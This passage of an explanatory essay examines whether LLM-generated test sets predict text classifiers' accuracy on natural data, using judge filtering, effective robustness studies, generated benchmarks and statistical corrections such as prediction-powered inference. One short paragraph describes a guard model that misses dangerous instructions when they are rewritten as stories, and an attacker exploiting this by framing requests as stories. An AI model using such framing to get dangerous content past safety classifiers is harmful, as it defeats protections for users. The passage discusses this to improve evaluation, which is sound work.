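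A text that fits no label has to be removed from a test set, even if removing such texts from training data would not help training. In one of the eight tasks, classifying emotions in tweets, about a fifth of a sample of generated texts fit no label.

### How filters remove the informative samples

Evaluators often keep only the generated samples on which several LLM judges agree. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes texts that are hard to classify, because judges disagree about those too. Suppose a set of 1,000 correctly labelled samples contains 800 clear texts and 200 borderline ones, and the classifier gets 97% of the clear texts and 65% of the borderline ones right. Its accuracy is 90.6%. If the judges agree on 95% of the clear texts and 30% of the borderline ones, 820 samples remain, and accuracy on them is 94.7%. The filter has discarded 18% of the samples but 53% of the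 classifier's errors.

Classifiers trained on generated data also tend to do worse on texts that people label differently. Li, Zhu and colleagues had several people label real texts from each of their ten tasks, then removed the texts with the least agreement in steps. On eight of the tasks, BERT trained on generated data became more accurate as they removed more of these texts. Classifiers trained on real data showed the same trend, though usually more weakly.

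A developer who can retrain the classifier can look for borderline samples directly. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, record the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label at $T$ points during training. The mean of these probabilities is the sample's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\gamma)^2}$$

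Easy samples have high confidence and low variability, and hard samples are low in both. Ambiguous samples have high variability and tend to lie near the boundary between labels. A sample with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.53 and a variability of 0.24, so it would probably count as ambiguous. An evaluator can compare the mix of easy, hard and ambiguous samples before and after filtering. Someone should read the hard samples first, because they may be mislabeled. Lago and colleagues also show the generator examples of each kind and ask it for ambiguous ones, which is one way to replace samples that a filter removes.

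When judges disagree about a text, the evaluator can send it to human annotators instead of discarding it. In the example above, the annotators would read 180 texts. If they agree on a label, the text stays in the test with that label. If they disagree, the text may have no single correct label, and the evaluator can report such texts separately, comparing the classifier's probability for each label with the share of annotators who chose it.

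## Whether results on generated samples predict results on natural ones

Even after checking the labels, controlling for the generator's style and keeping the borderline samples, an evaluator may still not know whether the results hold for natural text. Evaluators use scores on generated samples to conclude that a classifier has a weakness that would also appear on natural text, that one classifier is better than another, or that a classifier will reach a certain accuracy in use. The same test can support one of these conclusions and be misleading about the others.

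### Finding failures, ranking classifiers and estimating accuracy

Showing that a failure also occurs on natural samples takes the least evidence. Suppose a guard model misses dangerous instructions when a generator rewrites them as stories. Once the evaluator has confirmed the labels, a few dozen unsafe stories written by people are enough to check whether the guard model misses those too.

A real failure may hardly affect overall accuracy. If stories make up 0.5% of the texts the guard model screens, and its error rate on them is 20 points higher than on other texts, the failure lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. But it could still be serious, because an attacker who knows about it can write every request as a story.

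To show that a generated test ranks classifiers correctly, an evaluator needs several classifiers with scores on both generated and natural text. The same scores show how well the test estimates accuracy, but a test can do well on one and badly on the other. These are invented accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | Natural text | Generated test 1 | Generated test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 83 |
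| B | 84 | 76 | 85 |
| C | 78 | 70 | 84 |

Test 1 ranks the classifiers correctly, although its scores are 8 to 10 points too low. Test 2's scores are closer on average (off by 4.7 points instead of 8.7), but it ranks the best classifier last.

Both comparisons need natural text, but an evaluator who has natural text from the new source has less need for a generated test. In practice, evaluators have to compare results on generated and natural samples for sources where they already have natural text, and assume that the relationship also holds for the new source.

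### What synthetic tests predicted for image classifiers

Researchers have studied this relationship most thoroughly for images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models in 213 conditions. All the models classified photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The natural shifts used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure. The synthetic shifts altered existing images, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny pixel changes computed to mislead the model.

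More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to models without any special robustness training, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference from that expectation:

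$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose that models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 70% on the shifted set, and models with 90% typically get 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted set.

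For the standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00). A synthetic test therefore helps predict ImageNetV2 accuracy only if it predicts the differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. The synthetic tests mostly failed to predict these differences, which are called effective robustness. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

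The correlations may be low partly because even the best of the highly accurate models gained only about two points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so measurement noise could hide a relationship. Taori and colleagues also found that some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors of natural robustness than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on blurred or brightened images were not much more robust to natural shifts between datasets, so robustness to these corruptions may predict natural robustness without causing it.

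Robustness from adversarial training did carry over to one kind of natural shift, the small changes between neighbouring video frames. On one video test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable models without the training, by an average of 8.5 points for one common architecture.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

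Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They began with 40 corruptions and measured how far training on one made a model robust to another. They used these measurements to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. They then drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each of several designs. For each selection, they correlated the accuracy drops of 21 models with the same models' drops on five natural test sets. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are existing synthetic benchmarks:

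| Corruptions in the test | Mean correlation with natural test sets |
|---|---|
| 6, from two groups | 0.668 |
| 6, from three groups | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six groups | 0.716 |
| 18, from all six groups | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.650 |

Covering more groups improved prediction even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When some groups supplied many more corruptions than others, the correlation for selections of 12 fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. But with only 21 models, the advantage over ImageNet-C is small enough to depend on which models the researchers chose. On ImageNetV2, the existing benchmarks predicted better than the new selections (0.857 and 0.920, against 0.785).

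The correlation of 0.857 that Laugros and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNetV2 seems to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, and if better models have smaller drops, the drops on any two tests will correlate. They checked that the models they compared had similar ordinary accuracy, but those models range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general quality may still explain part of the correlation.

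An invented example with four text classifiers shows how large this effect can be. The last two columns give effective robustness in points, from a straight-line fit to the four classifiers:

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Generated test | Natural test | Robustness, generated | Robustness, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 64 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 85 | 74 | 73 | −1 | +3 |
| C | 90 | 79 | 72 | −1 | −3 |
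| D | 95 | 86 | 81 | +1 | +1 |

Accuracy on generated samples has a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on natural ones, but the robustness columns have a correlation of exactly 0. The generated test predicts natural accuracy well but adds no information beyond held-out accuracy.

### From images to text

Both studies concern images and predate the use of prompted generators. Their correlations don't apply to text, because blurring a photograph is very different from rewriting a review. A generator can change the subject, tone and vocabulary together, which is closer to a natural shift, but it also adds its own phrasing. The correlations for text could therefore be higher or lower. Taori and colleagues mention one earlier study of language, in which Belinkov and Bisk compared synthetic and natural substitutions of single words and found limited transfer of robustness between them.

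The need to control for ordinary accuracy carries over to text, since it applies to classifiers of any kind. The advice to cover several unrelated kinds of change equally is plausible for text but needs testing. For example, an average over ten writing styles and one test of length would mostly reflect style, so an evaluator following this advice would not report it.

Variety also seems to matter when a model generates the test images from scratch. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) finds that synthetic collections of faces differ greatly in how well they agree with real benchmarks, and attributes this mainly to the diversity of the data. The best collections also resembled real data more closely and separated individuals more clearly, so diversity may not be the only cause. Collections that worked well as benchmarks also tended to work well as training data. If the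 same is true of text, a generated set that trains a poor classifier, as GPT-3.5's sarcastic headlines did, is probably also a poor test set.

### Generated benchmarks for text

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) compared generated test sets with real ones. It used six datasets for classifying intents, rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names in a text. Six language models, two each from the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families, wrote imitations of these datasets from a task description and a few real examples. The same six models then did the tasks without worked examples on both the real and the generated data.

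To compare absolute scores, Maheshwari and colleagues averaged the squared differences between each model's real and generated score. The square root of that average gives a typical difference. For rankings they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both tests order the models identically. The table gives the results when they averaged each model's score over all six generated sets:

| Dataset and measure | Typical difference in score | Rank correlation |
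|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 7 intents (F1) | under 7 points | 0.94 |
| ATIS, 17 intents (F1) | about 24 points | 0.94 |
| News headlines, similarity (Pearson) | about 20 points | 0.83 |
| Tweets and news, similarity (Pearson) | about 17 points | 0.83 |
| Names in literary texts (partial-match F1) | under 7 points | 0.60 |
| Names in political texts (partial-match F1) | about 14 points | 0.20 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that generated data predicts rankings well but absolute scores poorly. That holds for ATIS and the similarity tasks, but on the literary names the scores were close and the ranking was mediocre. Other generated sets have often been easier than human-written ones, but because the differences here are squared, the figures don't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

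Six models are few for a rank correlation. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.77 or more about one time in twenty, and a correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbouring models swapped places. The models also differ greatly in ability, and ranking GPT-4o above the small Llama-3-8B is easier than ordering two guard models that differ by a point.

A model may also rank higher on data it generated itself. Maheshwari and colleagues measured how much better each model did on its own data than on the other models' data, relative to the average model. They report that small models had an advantage on their own data and large ones didn't, but their figures support this only for the Mixtral family, where the advantage averaged 6 points for the smaller model and 2 points for the larger one. GPT-4o had a larger advantage than GPT-4o-mini, and the smaller Llama model did worse on its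 own data. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over several generators, which protects against choosing a bad one, although individual generators sometimes gave better rankings than the average.

The main limitation for out-of-distribution testing is that the generated sets were meant to resemble the real ones. The experiment tests how well a generator imitates a dataset, but an evaluator testing for shift wants to know whether a generated change has the same effect as a natural one. Of Chua and colleagues' two detectors of off-topic prompts, the one with higher recall on generated pairs had lower recall on outside prompts, which is a small warning that the effects may differ.

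A proper test would need perhaps fifteen or more trained classifiers, a natural shift such as film reviews to product reviews, and a generated version of the same shift. The researchers would calculate each classifier's effective robustness on both shifts and correlate the results. With fifteen classifiers, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The test would also need several natural shifts, each with a generated version, because work on images has shown that a synthetic test can predict results on one natural shift but not on another.

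### A successful case with patient records

The best result for generated tests comes from tables. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, present 3S Testing, which trains a generative model on the real test set and uses it to produce a larger or shifted one. The user chooses the variables $x_c$ that will change, such as age, and supplies their new distribution $p^s(x_c)$. The generator fills in the remaining variables $x_r$, including the label, from the relationships it learned:

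$$p^s(x) = p(x_r \mid x_c)\,p^s(x_c)$$

The researchers trained several prediction models on American cancer records and used generated data to estimate how accurate they would be on British patients. They gave the generator the values of some British variables but no complete British records. For the seven models with published figures, the estimates were off by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, while accuracy on the American test set was off by 17.0 to 34.6 points. The estimates also put the models in the correct order. Three other methods had average errors of 20 to 25 points, even though they used complete but unlabelled British records.

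The experiment had advantages that a test of text classifiers usually lacks. A patient record has a fixed set of named variables, and the researchers knew how some of them were distributed in Britain. The estimates improved as they supplied more of these variables. The method also assumes that the other variables depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. A prompted language model, by contrast, hasn't learned from the evaluator's test set how length, product and verdict are related. An evaluator could approximate the method for a shopping site by generating reviews that match the site's typical review length and its share of reviews for each type of product. The estimate would still be wrong if customers complained in ways that these figures don't capture.

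### Correcting a language model's labels with human ones

Some researchers favour combining the two kinds of evidence. Taori and colleagues recommend natural tests in addition to synthetic ones, though they also consider synthetic tests useful in themselves, for example for security. van Breugel and colleagues found that adding generated data to the real test set almost always helped. Statistical methods can also use a small amount of reliable data to correct a large amount of unreliable data.

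The best-known method uses natural text with machine-made labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, supplement a reliable dataset with predictions from a machine-learning system, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 product reviews from a new site. A language model labels all of them, and the classifier agrees with its labels 84% of the time. People also label a random sample of 400 further reviews from the site. On that sample, the classifier agrees with the human labels 80% of the time and with the language model's labels 85% of the time. The language model's labels therefore make the classifier look 5 points better than it is, and the evaluator subtracts the excess:

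$$0.84 + (0.80 - 0.85) = 0.79$$

In general, let $m$ be 1 when the classifier agrees with the language model on a review and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the same for agreement with people. With $N$ machine-labelled reviews and $n$ that also have human labels, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i), \qquad \text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-m)}{n}}$$

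The human labels alone would give 80%. The corrected estimate is a point lower because the language model's labels suggest that the sample of 400 was slightly easier than the rest (85% against 84%). If the language model mislabels 9% of the reviews, the correction also reduces the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.5. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 690 labeled reviews. If the language model's labels were less accurate, the estimate would still be valid, but the method would save fewer human labels.

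### Why the correction fails for generated text

The formula depends on both sets of reviews coming from the same population. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 10,000 product reviews with generated ones, and the classifier agrees with the language model on 91% of them. The formula then gives 0.91 + (0.80 − 0.85) = 0.86, which is well above the classifier's accuracy on the site. The correction still accounts for wrong labels, but not for the generated reviews being easier to classify. If people labelled a sample of the generated reviews instead, the formula would give a sound estimate of accuracy on generated reviews, but not of accuracy on the site.

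Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, avoid the problem by generating each text from a particular real one. In their set-up, people label a small share of the real texts, and a language model labels everything, including the generated texts. A simplified version for classifier accuracy shows why the pairing helps. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of 400 human-labelled reviews. It agrees with the language model's labels on 92% of the texts generated from those 400, and on 90% of the texts generated from all 10,000 reviews. The 400 were therefore probably a little easier than average, and the evaluator adjusts for that:

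$$0.80 - \lambda\,(0.92 - 0.90)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 79%. If generated text were 5 points easier throughout, both 0.92 and 0.90 would rise by 5 points and the estimate would stay the same. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the classifier's errors on real reviews match its errors on their generated partners. If the errors are unrelated, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the generated text has no effect on the estimate. In this example, 0.5 is best if the correlation between them is about 0.38, and the 400 human labels then give about as precise an estimate as 465 would alone. The gain is modest because a classifier that misclassifies a real review often classifies its generated partner correctly.

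Byun and colleagues use a more general estimator and report a larger reduction in the number of human labels needed, in some cases by more than half. They tested it on regression coefficients, such as the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, so the reduction may differ for classifier accuracy. In their experiments, generated data alone gave greatly biased estimates. The method needs real texts and human labels from the population of interest, so it doesn't suit a classifier that has no users yet.

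### Learning the gap from earlier tasks

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) covers the case where there is no real data from the new source. Its method uses earlier tasks that have both real and generated data, and measures the gap between the two results on each task. Suppose a company has launched its sentiment classifier on 19 sites, and on each one the classifier scored between 1 and 12 points lower on real reviews than it had on generated ones. If the classifier now gets 90% on generated reviews for a new site, the company can expect between 78% and 89% on real ones. If the average gap was 6 points, the best single estimate is 84%.

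Suppose the gap (the score on real samples minus the score on generated ones) is known for 19 earlier tasks, and the gap on a new task is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The chance that the new gap is the smallest or the largest is then 2 in 20. Adding the smallest and largest earlier gaps to the new score on generated samples therefore gives an interval with at least 90% coverage for the score on a comparable real sample. With fewer than 19 earlier tasks, the method can't give a finite 90% interval, although nine are enough for 80%.

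Tan and Zrnic tried the method on an American election survey, using a GPT model to simulate the respondents. They wanted to estimate how warmly various groups felt about one another on a scale from 0 to 100, and used 33 tasks from the previous round of the survey. Intervals computed as if the model's answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages. The corrected intervals were wider and contained the true values at close to the target rate of 85%.

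The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning it could just as well have come at any other place in the series. A company that moves from English kitchenware sites to a Portuguese travel site can't assume this. Tan and Zrnic let the user give similar tasks more weight. They show that coverage declines gradually as the tasks become less alike, but the user can't measure the decline without real data from the new task. A company without its own records could use public benchmarks as the earlier tasks. Fomin's 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts would give 18 gaps, one too few for a 90% interval, and the company's own traffic may not resemble any of the datasets.

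Once the classifier has users, people can label some of the users' texts. The evaluator can then calculate one interval from these labels and another from the earlier gaps, splitting the permitted error between the two, and keep the range where they overlap.
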